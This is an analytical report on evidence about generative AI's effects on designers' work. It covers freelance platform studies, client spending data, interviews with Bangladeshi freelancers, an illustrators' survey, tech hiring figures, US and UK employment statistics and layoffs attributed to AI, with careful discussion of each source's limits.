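
The gap between 2.1% and 17% is smaller than it looks. Hui and colleagues counted jobs per freelancer, and only for people who still had an active profile in April 2023. If posts fall from 100 to 83 and freelancers from 50 to 42, those who remain still average about two jobs each. The 2.1% is also not a simple percentage, because the researchers transformed the job counts to handle the many months in which a freelancer started no jobs. For writers, a 2% fall on this scale after ChatGPT's release accompanied a drop of about a tenth in the chance of starting any job in a given month. The figure for designers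 probably understates their loss in the same way.

The image results alone have the weakness of a short baseline. The data start in January 2022 and the image generator DALL-E 2 came out that April, leaving only a few months to check that designers and other freelancers had been following similar trends. Hui and colleagues partly make up for this by comparing freelancers with their own results a year earlier, which gave similar and often larger effects.

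The Decoder, a publication about AI, reports that job posts in the study by Demirci and colleagues showed no sign of recovery, but suggests that a crisis in the games industry may have contributed to the fall. This is plausible for a category that includes 3D modelling, but the crisis is less likely to have affected demand for logos and leaflets.

Liu and colleagues think image generators were still too limited to affect these markets. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancing in Kenya, points out that this contradicts the evidence of losses in graphic work. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect was zero, and studies can differ in which jobs they count as image work. Two studies that used different measures both found losses, so some early loss of image work is more likely than none, though its size is much less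 certain.

Teutloff and colleagues studied ChatGPT, which couldn't draw when it was released, so they treated graphic design and illustration as unaffected. They called a skill "substitutable" if a non-expert could do the work about as well with ChatGPT, and "complementary" if the work still needed an expert but AI could at least halve the expert's time. Job posts for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell by 7%. Demand for the unaffected skills grew, so the fall relative to them was 25%. If image generators were reducing demand for designers at the time, the unaffected group grew less than it otherwise would have, and ChatGPT's true effect on substitutable skills was larger than 25%.

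They found that overall demand for complementary skills, which include web design, didn't change significantly, but posts for novices fell by about 15% relative to novice posts in the unaffected group. Among substitutable skills, the significant fall was in jobs of up to three weeks. A web designer with a long contract may therefore have noticed no change, while a beginner looking for a small first job may have found fewer. The labels "complementary" and "substitutable" are based on what AI could do in November 2022, and current interface generators have probably made some web design substitutable.

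All these figures describe early effects. The tools have improved enormously since 2023 and many more clients know how to use them.

### Whether a good record protects a freelancer

Studies differ on how highly rated freelancers fared. Hui and colleagues compared people by past earnings, number of jobs, success rate and hourly rate, among other measures, and found no sign that a better record reduced the losses. They call their evidence that top freelancers fared worse only "suggestive", because many of the estimates could be due to chance. The result was clear for image work, where designers who had earned more before DALL-E 2 lost more jobs and income after it. In their article for Brookings, the same researchers state without this caution that experienced freelancers were hit hardest.

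Other research suggests that stronger freelancers coped better. A 2023 study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan, summarised by Teutloff and colleagues, found that after image-generating AI arrived, lower-tier designers left a crowdsourcing platform, while more capable ones moved to complex tasks where they competed less directly with AI.

Liu and colleagues found a similar split when they tracked freelancers' moves into new skills. Posts for jobs close to ChatGPT's abilities ("exposed" jobs) fell by about 22%, but bids fell by only 17%, so more people competed for each job. Some freelancers responded by bidding for programming work, which paid about 44% more per job. Freelancers with a perfect rating raised programming's share of their bids by 7 percentage points, from about 36%, while everybody else raised it by 1.4 points. Exposed freelancers who moved into programming earned about 12% more per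 bid. Total earnings fell by about 21% among those who kept relying on exposed work.

The comparison reflects talent less than it seems to, because three quarters of freelancers had no reviews and "everybody else" is therefore mostly newcomers. The freelancers who moved may also have been those who were already good at learning, in which case the same move would have helped others less. The analysis also excludes image jobs, so it is only indirect evidence that learning to code will protect designers.

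These results can all be true. A busy illustrator has more commissions to lose than a beginner who has none, but may also find it easier to win other kinds of work. Hui and colleagues couldn't see much of that adjustment, because they knew only the occupation on each person's profile in April 2023 and excluded anyone who offered services in more than one. An illustrator who had switched to animation by then would count as an animator, and one who offered both would be excluded. Their study is therefore better evidence that a good record doesn't protect demand for the old service than that successful freelancers end up worse off.

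### What clients bought later

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending and employs Stevens. More than half of the firms that paid freelance marketplaces in early 2022 paid them nothing in the second quarter of 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of all spending that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%, while the share that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%.

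The first figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because firms hire freelancers irregularly. If a fifth of the remaining clients stopped hiring each year for ordinary reasons, 49% would have stopped after three years even without AI (1 − 0.8³). Stevens therefore compares firms that had relied on marketplaces to different degrees. The firms that had relied on them most cut their marketplace spending most, and spent about 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut. AI didn't necessarily do a dollar's worth of work for those 3 cents, because a growing firm may have hired an employee or started paying its favourite freelancer directly. The records also cover all kinds of freelance work, so they don't show what happened to design specifically.

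*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures by category. Its authors work for OpenAI and Upwork, which would both benefit from evidence that AI creates freelance work. The table shows each category's share of Upwork posts and of a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. The relative changes are calculated from the published shares.

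| Category | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in a year | Relative change | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 points | −1% | 2.30% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 points | −11% | 5.91% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.16% | −0.68 points | −12% | 0.15% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 points | +16% | 1.02% |

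Graphic design's share of posts hardly changed, while illustration and web design each lost more than a tenth of theirs. But a steady share still means fewer posts if the total falls. Chin and colleagues report that content writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, which implies that the total was falling. They give no totals for the following year, so the number of graphic design posts may have fallen by much more than 1%.

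In the Upwork data, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for posts that involved AI than for similar posts that didn't. Most of the difference probably reflects bigger projects rather than better pay, because the hourly rates clients offered were only about 1.5% higher, while freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours.

Some of these projects combine tasks that clients used to buy separately, such as generating a video with AI, editing it and adding motion graphics. Such projects suit designers with several skills but may replace commissions that would once have gone to two or three specialists. On average, posts with AI include only slightly more tasks than posts without it (3.35 versus 3.19).

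### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) asked 30 Bangladeshi freelancers why they would use a tool that threatens their own market, which platform records don't explain. The interviews took place between May and August 2025, and 25 of the participants were students. Hasan, who had freelanced online for three years, found the participants through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups.

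| | All 30 | The 11 in design and media |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for freelance work | 21 | 10 |
| Said it was replacing freelance work | 16 | 7 |
| Both | 13 | 6 |
| Expected others to be replaced | 11 | 4 |

Most participants who thought AI would replace people expected it to replace others rather than themselves. Five said it would affect beginners or people who didn't update their skills, three said simple tasks such as banners and basic logos, and three said other fields. A web developer thought that AI was very bad for graphic design and content writing but that web work was still in demand. One participant had left graphic design for academic writing because AI had taken the basic design tasks, although the platform studies found larger early losses in writing than in design.

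Learning to use AI is sensible protection if AI replaces only people who can't use it well. It can also be the best choice for a designer who expects AI to harm the whole profession. Suppose a logo sells for $20 and takes ten hours, so the designer earns $2 an hour. The first designer to use AI finishes in two hours, charges $16 to win the job and earns $8 an hour. Others follow, and competition brings the price down to $4. Designers who use AI are back to $2 an hour, while one who refuses still takes ten hours and earns 40 cents an hour. Refusing did not keep the price up. Designers' total income falls unless clients order at least five times as many logos.

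Hasan calls this pattern the "adoption bind". Several accounts fit it. One designer said that a logo that used to take three to five days now took at most 15 minutes. Another said that there used to be an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but that prices had since fallen to between $1 and $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers first, and then AI and template services such as Canva. Only three participants described pressure on prices directly, and none thought that their own use of AI had lowered what they could charge. The adoption bind is therefore plausible but still needs testing, and Hasan suggests tracking the price of the same task over time.

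Freelancers also have to retrain on unpaid time. Ten of the 30 said that AI forced them to change or update their skills. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that the problem can reinforce itself. As prices fall, freelancers have less time to learn skills in depth and rely more on AI, which leaves them with fewer skills that clients can't get from AI. The argument is plausible for someone who sells $2 logos, but it is a prediction about people's skills rather than a measurement of them.

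### Illustrators who report lost commissions

Many illustrators find work through agents, publishers and regular clients, so the platform studies miss much of their market. The Society of Authors, a British trade union whose members include illustrators, ran a survey in January 2024. Of the illustrators who replied, 26% said that they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said that it had reduced the value of their income.

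The union has more than 12,000 members, and fewer than 800 people across all its professions answered the survey. Illustrators who had lost a commission had more reason to reply. If they were twice as likely to reply as other illustrators, the true share who had lost one would be about 15% instead of 26%. The 26% figure would be about right if both groups were equally likely to reply, but the survey results can't be used to determine which estimate is closer.

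Illustrators can also be wrong about why they lost work. A publisher that stops commissioning an illustrator may have generated its covers, cut its budget or found someone cheaper, and it seldom explains. Some illustrators will therefore blame AI when the cause was something else, and others will never learn that a client used AI instead of offering them a job. The survey question also doesn't distinguish between losing one small commission and losing most of a year's work. The survey is good evidence that some illustrators had lost work by early 2024, but weak evidence of how much the profession had lost.

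### Clients who do the work themselves

A missing job post could mean that the client now does the designer's task, which would move the boundary between client and designer. It could also mean that the client hired an employee, went to another platform or dropped the project. Hui and colleagues couldn't separate a fall in client demand from a change in how many jobs freelancers took on.

The ChatGPT figures support the idea that clients are doing more themselves, at least for illustration. Art and illustration's share of ChatGPT conversations is more than five times their share of Upwork posts. But the sample includes personal use, such as a parent generating a birthday card, where the user probably wouldn't have hired an illustrator anyway.

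Chin and colleagues compared 63 categories of work. In 43 of them, either people used ChatGPT heavily for the work and it lost share on Upwork, or they used it little and the work gained share. Web and mobile design was an exception in the latest year, losing share even though people hardly used ChatGPT for it. Clients may be using website generators, which these data don't cover, or asking developers to do the design.

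The Bangladeshi interviews show how clients can do the first part of a job with AI and pay a freelancer only for the rest. One graphic designer said that many clients now generate an idea with AI and send it as the brief, which she then has to redo. A web developer described clients who build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck and need a fairly senior person to finish it. Product managers who bring designers a working prototype do something similar, but freelancers are paid by the job and may lose the fee for the first part.

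When a client generates the final picture, as with the shop's parcel, an illustrator has little left to do, and the client may accept a worse picture because it costs almost nothing.

Clients can also push prices down without using AI themselves. One marketer in Hasan's study, who also took on design projects, asked clients why they offered less than her price and was told, "I can do this with AI, too." She still did the work, so AI didn't displace her, but she earned less. If a freelancer can't afford to lose the job, the client can get a lower price even if the client's own image would have been poor.

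Platforms could measure how often each of these things happens by asking clients who used to post design jobs what they did with their most recent one. They could also compare what clients offer for the same kind of logo from year to year. Counting posts would not reveal the marketer's loss, because her client did post the job.

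## Hiring of designers, product managers and engineers up to late 2026

An employer that needs fewer designers can stop recruiting them, so a fall in salaried design work may appear in hiring data well before any layoffs. The main recent figures come from *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which the founder of Lenny's Newsletter published in November. It combines data from TrueUp, which tracks open jobs at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, and Live Data Technologies, which follows the careers of 124 million professionals and supplies the figures for US hires.

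Since the start of 2023, openings have risen 56% for product managers (PMs) and 43% for engineers. Rachitsky describes design as "at a record low" in the opening summary but gives no figure. In March, *State of the product job market in early 2026* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported a TrueUp count of about 5,700 open design jobs, hardly changed since early 2023. AI First Designer (2025), a newsletter that worked with TrueUp, gave a low of 4,344 in 2024. If the record low refers to openings, and TrueUp still counts them the same way, design openings must have fallen by about a quarter between March and November 2026.

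However, TrueUp's totals conflict. A preview of its *Design Job Report* (2026) lists only 2,542 open design jobs in April. Design openings are unlikely to have halved in a month, so the two counts probably cover different companies or kinds of job. The comparison between roles is more reliable than any single total.

The *State of Talent Report* (2026) from the venture capital firm SignalFire compares recent hiring, including design hires, with hiring in 2019. It covers 12 large technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and early-stage startups with leading investors.

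| | Designers | Product managers | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open jobs worldwide, March 2026 | about 5,700 | over 7,300 | over 67,000 |
| Change in openings since early 2023 | roughly none by March 2026 | +56% by November | +43% by November |
| Hires at 12 large companies, against 2019 | −48% | −39% | −11% |
| Hires at early-stage startups, against 2019 | −22% | +2% | +7% |

Design hiring is weak in both sources, but they differ on PM hiring. Rachitsky finds that it held up best among five core roles, with PMs' share of hires into those roles rising from 16% in 2021 to 21%. At the large companies in SignalFire's data, PM hiring fell much more than engineering hiring. The two analyses cover different companies and start in different years, which may partly explain the difference. PMs' share of hires can also rise while the number of PMs hired falls. If total hires into the five roles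 fell by more than 24%, PM hires fell too (0.16 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.76). A drop that large is quite possible, because US companies hired 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak.

PM openings also seem to have stopped growing. Rachitsky put them 75% above their 2023 low in both March and November.

### Why openings can rise while hires fall

The number of jobs open at any moment is the number that employers post each month multiplied by the average number of months each job stays open. If companies post 100 engineering jobs a month and fill each one in two months, 200 are open at any time. If they later post 80 a month and take three months to fill each one, 240 are open, which is 20% more than before even though hires have fallen by 20%.

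Engineering openings have risen 44% since January 2024, while hires have fallen 17%. If both figures described the same companies and employers eventually filled every job, the average job would now stay open about 73% longer (1.44 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 1.73). The real change could be smaller because the openings are worldwide, the hires are only in the United States, and TrueUp tracks more companies than it did in 2025.

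Rachitsky concludes that demand is growing for product managers and slowing for engineers, but that great candidates for both jobs are getting harder to hire. Employers may also have become more cautious. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a manager whose two senior positions had been open for months. Another engineer had heard from recruiters that each job attracts more than 1,000 applicants, 98% of them considered unqualified. Employers seem cautious about hiring designers too. Scott and Greene (2026), in *How to pivot your design career*, quote a hiring manager who says "teams have little appetite to hire on potential".

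A shortage of good candidates should raise the pay employers offer, but caution about hiring shouldn't. Rachitsky's figures on openings and hires don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a designer who retrains as a PM because of the 56% rise may see many jobs advertised but get few offers.

### Official figures for the United States and Britain

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts graphic designers separately from web and digital interface designers, the category closest to UX designers. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026) compiles data from the bureau's wage survey, which covers only employees, while the bureau's projections also include self-employed people.

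| | Graphic designers | Web and digital interface designers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, May 2025 | 197,830 | 113,330 |
| All jobs, including self-employed | 265,900 (2024) | 132,700 (2025) |
| Projected growth over ten years | 2% (2024–34) | 6% (2025–35) |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $62,960 | $104,000 |
| Change in median pay since 2015, after inflation | −1.2% | +17.8% |

The number of employed graphic designers fell by 16,430, or 7.7%, between May 2024 and May 2025. That is nearly three times the 5,600 jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the occupation to gain in ten years. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the fall. The bureau gave an earlier estimate for graphic designers a standard error of 0.7%, which would put the margin of error for a difference between two such estimates at roughly 2%. But the bureau's survey is not designed to track changes from one year to the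 next, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

Employment in other occupations exposed to AI fell much less on average. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), it fell by 0.2% across 18 of them over the same period, while total employment rose by 0.8%.

The outlook for web and digital interface designers seems better. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 8,000 more jobs by 2035. Employment had risen from 128,900 in 2024 to 132,700 in 2025, but the self-employed share also rose, from 10% to 13%. Applying those rounded shares gives about 116,000 employees in 2024 and 115,400 in 2025, so self-employment could account for the whole increase. Some of the newly self-employed may have started companies, and others may have turned to freelancing because they couldn't find a job.

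The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects online retail to create work for web designers, but warns that AI may let people in other occupations do basic web tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau says it generally adjusts its projections for new technology conservatively, and only where it has convincing evidence, and it describes the uncertainty about AI as very high. Its 6% projection therefore does not rule out a serious decline.

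TrueUp's counts leave out companies outside technology, where many designers work. About 40% of web and digital interface designers work in the information and computer systems design industries, and many of the rest work for banks, wholesalers or themselves. Design hiring could be weak at software firms and steadier elsewhere, and TrueUp's counts would not show the difference.

British figures fit that possibility. *ИИ пока не вытесняет дизайнеров с рынка труда* (2026), the Russian trade publication Sostav's summary of a Guardian article, reports that UK design employment rose 15% between 2020 and 2025, to more than 2.27 million. Growth was 20% among designers at companies outside the design industry but only 6% within it.

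The British definition must be far broader than the American one. The two US occupations together have about 400,000 jobs in a much larger country, and the British article quotes the head of a society of garden designers. Growth from 2020 also includes any recovery from the pandemic. The figures show that design employment in Britain has not collapsed overall, but a fall in jobs for interface designers could easily go unnoticed in such a large total.

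### When a designer becomes a design engineer

Official job categories can also make a change of title look like a job loss. If the online shop's product designer starts coding his own screens and becomes a "design engineer", a statistician may count him as a web developer or software developer. The number of designers then falls by one and the number of developers rises by one, even though he still decides how the shop's checkout works.

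Scott, who writes about design careers, reports that many product designers now present themselves as design engineers. Design Drift, an anonymous tracker of job advertisements, lists 2,027 design jobs, of which 259 are for design engineers. If another tracker counted those 259 as engineering jobs, its design total would be 13% lower.

Such a change would barely show in the engineering figures. If employers retitled 1,000 of the 5,700 design jobs open in March as engineering jobs, design openings would fall by 18%, while engineering openings would rise by 1.5%. Titles such as LinkedIn's "full stack builder" also make the product manager figures hard to interpret, because a dataset might count a builder who does a lot of design as a PM.

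Retitling designers as engineers probably doesn't explain the whole fall in design hires. SignalFire finds that front-end engineers' share of all engineers has fallen by about 25% since ChatGPT's release. That share should have risen if large numbers of designers had moved into front-end engineering. SignalFire attributes the fall to AI that lets back-end engineers generate interfaces as well. Some retitled designers may be in other engineering categories, but demand for interface specialists seems to have weakened, whether they are called designers or front-end engineers.

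### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied whether adopting generative AI reduces junior employment. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build or run generative AI in its own operations, and used an AI model to separate these advertisements from ones that merely mentioned AI.

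By March 2025, 10,433 firms met this test. They made up 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared adopters with other firms using difference-in-differences, which researchers have also used to study freelance platforms.

| Comparison | Result for junior employment |
|---|---|
| Adopters against other firms, from early 2023 | about 9% lower after six quarters |
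| Juniors against seniors within the same firms | about 9% lower after six quarters |
| Occupations highly exposed to AI against less exposed ones | about 7% lower by early 2025 |
| Before and after each firm's first such advertisement | about 8% lower after eight quarters |

Senior employment did not fall comparably. Most of the decline in junior employment came from reduced hiring, and juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave.

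The paper attributes the decline to two effects. AI takes over some of the simplest tasks, which juniors usually do, and it makes juniors faster at their remaining tasks, so a firm may need fewer of them. The paper adds that AI may also let juniors take over some senior tasks, which would increase demand for them.

The second effect depends on how easily a firm can replace one task with more of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ). If AI raises juniors' productivity by a share δ, the hours that the firm needs for each remaining task change by a factor of (1 + δ)^(σ − 1), before a separate cost saving that reduces them further. A checkout page needs a form, a payment step and error messages in fairly fixed proportions, so σ is low. With δ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the factor is 1.3^(−0.5) ≈ 0.88, or 12% fewer junior hours. The calculation holds the firm's output fixed,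 so a firm that used the savings to build many more products could still need more juniors.

The job advertisements support the first effect. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for juniors, but not in those for seniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that senior tasks were moving to juniors, which is discouraging for junior designers who hope to do user research while AI does the banner layouts.

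Adopters are larger and may have differed from other firms in ways that affected junior employment after 2022. The researchers found that the two groups had similar trends in junior employment before 2023, that the result held when comparing firms within the same industry, and that junior employment at adopting firms hadn't responded unusually to past interest-rate surprises. These checks make it less likely that interest rates or a technology slump alone explain the result, though they can't rule out every other difference between the firms.

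The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, though they can't test this directly with their data. If firms expected too much of AI, the fall could have been temporary, but AI has improved so much since then that a full recovery for that reason seems unlikely. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect on the whole economy, because some juniors whom adopters didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere.

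Other research is divided. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones at the same employers. A Danish study found no effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours, and two analyses of US household data found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. Newer US evidence suggests a larger effect. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) mentions an August 2026 Stanford study, which estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below the expected level.

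Hosseini and Lichtinger's main estimates combine designers with workers in all other occupations, so the 9% is not an estimate for junior designers, who could have done better or worse.

Job advertisements give a rough idea of how few design posts are junior. In the April preview from TrueUp, 65% of open design jobs were senior or higher, 31.5% were entry-level or mid-level, and 3.5% were internships. Design Drift lists 17 junior product designers and 10 associate ones among its 2,027 posts, although a beginner could also apply for some of the 226 jobs titled simply "Product Designer". Neither source gives an earlier share for comparison. SignalFire reports that entry-level hiring has fallen since 2019 by about 65% at the large companies and 76% at startups, but these figures cover all functions, not just design.

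AI is one possible explanation for these falls, and the supply of experienced candidates is another. SignalFire also finds that there are more of these candidates per opening than at any time in the past decade. Even without AI, an employer that can hire a designer with six years' experience for a modest salary has little reason to train a graduate.

### Competing explanations for weak design hiring

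Five explanations are common, and they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI lets other roles do design | Design falls behind PMs and engineers, most of all where AI use is heaviest | Design is behind, but the gap with engineering is smaller at startups |
| AI makes designers faster | Employers need fewer designers per product, and fewer engineers for the same reason | Hiring of both is down from 2019 at large companies, but design much more |
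| Companies over-hired in 2021 | All roles fall, then recover once the surplus has gone | All fell, and design openings hadn't recovered by 2026 |
| Interest rates rose | All roles fall, especially at startups that need investors' money | Startups are closer to their 2019 hiring than large companies |
| Employers blame AI for other cuts | The number of layoffs blamed on AI doesn't follow the use of AI | Fewer recent layoffs name AI, although more firms use it |

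Over-hiring and interest rates explain the start of the slump well. Hiring at the large companies in SignalFire's data peaked in 2022 at 63% above its 2019 level, then fell sharply in every function. Open design jobs fell below open PM jobs in mid-2023, which is early for AI to have been the cause. More than a year later, employees who tried an interface generator still found it hard to keep screens consistent. Merholz's argument that designers had neglected business knowledge while PMs gained it would fit this timing better than AI.

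A surplus from 2021 should be gone by now, though. SignalFire puts attrition among designers at about 13% a year. If a company had 30% too many designers in 2022 and replaced nobody who left, it would have the right number again in about two years (1.3 × 0.87² ≈ 0.98). Some companies may have had a larger surplus or replaced some of the designers who left, but over-hiring alone is a poor explanation for a record low in late 2026.

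Similarly, interest rates can explain why companies built fewer products, but not why openings for PMs and engineers recovered while those for designers didn't. Executives might see design as easier to postpone, but that leaves unexplained why they came to see it that way.

In his March analysis, Rachitsky suspects that AI lets engineers move so quickly that there is less opportunity, and less desire, to involve designers. SignalFire advises startups to merge front-end work, design and prototyping into "product builder" roles. It can influence the companies it funds, so its advice may contribute to the trend it reports.

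Compared with 2019, design hiring relative to engineering is down 27% at startups (0.78 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.73) and 42% at large companies (0.52 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 0.58). Roles seem to have blurred more at startups, since designers at early-stage companies were about twice as likely as those at public ones to ship AI-generated code. If this blurring were the main cause of the decline, startups should show the larger drop. Large companies had bigger design departments to cut, which may partly explain why their drop was larger.

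Companies would also hire fewer designers if AI made each one faster. Tunguz (2026), an investor, argues that AI eliminates "the marginal hire", since a team that would have added two people now manages with those it has. Tunguz's figures cover all technology jobs, where openings were up 16% in 2026 but still 45% below their 2022 peak. AI speeds up engineers too, so speed alone doesn't explain why design has suffered more. One possibility is that lower costs lead companies to build much more software but not to order many more screen designs. The earlier calculation with design hours shows how much demand would have to grow to offset designers' greater speed.

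Hiring data can't show whether designers are working faster or their colleagues are doing design work themselves, because either would reduce the number of design jobs per product. Records of who made the screens in each release would help distinguish the two. Many designers in the investors' survey had seen product managers and engineers contribute more to design, so colleagues are probably doing at least some of the design work.

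SignalFire finds that the proportion of designers at six leading AI laboratories is similar to that at the large technology companies, so a shift in hiring towards AI laboratories is unlikely to reduce design jobs much.

The end of the 2021 boom probably caused most of the initial fall, and AI is probably part of the reason design has not recovered with the other roles, though the evidence for AI's role is circumstantial. Demand also varies greatly within design. Verified Insider's *Design Hiring Observations* lists product designers who ship, design engineers and brand designers as most in demand. Scott, who runs the newsletter, hears from some designers with several offers and from others who have been out of work for years. Those who struggle include classically trained graphic designers and strong UX practitioners with weak visual skills.

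### Layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bank's analyst Sarah Dong sees weak job markets in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. Her view of graphic design is consistent with the official 7.7% fall, but it may not be independent evidence because Goldman also uses official employment data.

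The 208,000 figure relies on employers' statements and covers all occupations. Blaming AI rather than falling sales can make a company look modern to its investors, and a company can name AI when it was only one of several reasons. But the count leaves out designers whose employers let them go without mentioning AI, freelancers who lost commissions, and jobs that companies never advertised. Faisal adds that Goldman hasn't shown how it makes the count.

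Layoffs that companies attributed to AI averaged about 5,000 a month over 42 months, but October 2026 had only 1,200. According to 中财网's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the Goldman report, companies now mostly cite market and economic conditions, even though the share of US firms using AI has risen to 25%. If AI had caused most of these layoffs, the number should have risen as AI spread and improved. The fall suggests that companies blamed AI partly because it was fashionable to do so, although they may also have become warier of naming it as public opinion hardened.

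However, employers wrongly blaming layoffs on AI can't explain why design hiring is weak. Those employers still had some other reason to dismiss designers, such as lost sales or earlier over-hiring.

Layoffs are few now but could increase later. Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically put off layoffs due to automation until downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The online shop might keep all four of its designers while sales are growing, even if three could do the work, and cut the fourth job in the next recession, when it would probably give the recession as the reason.
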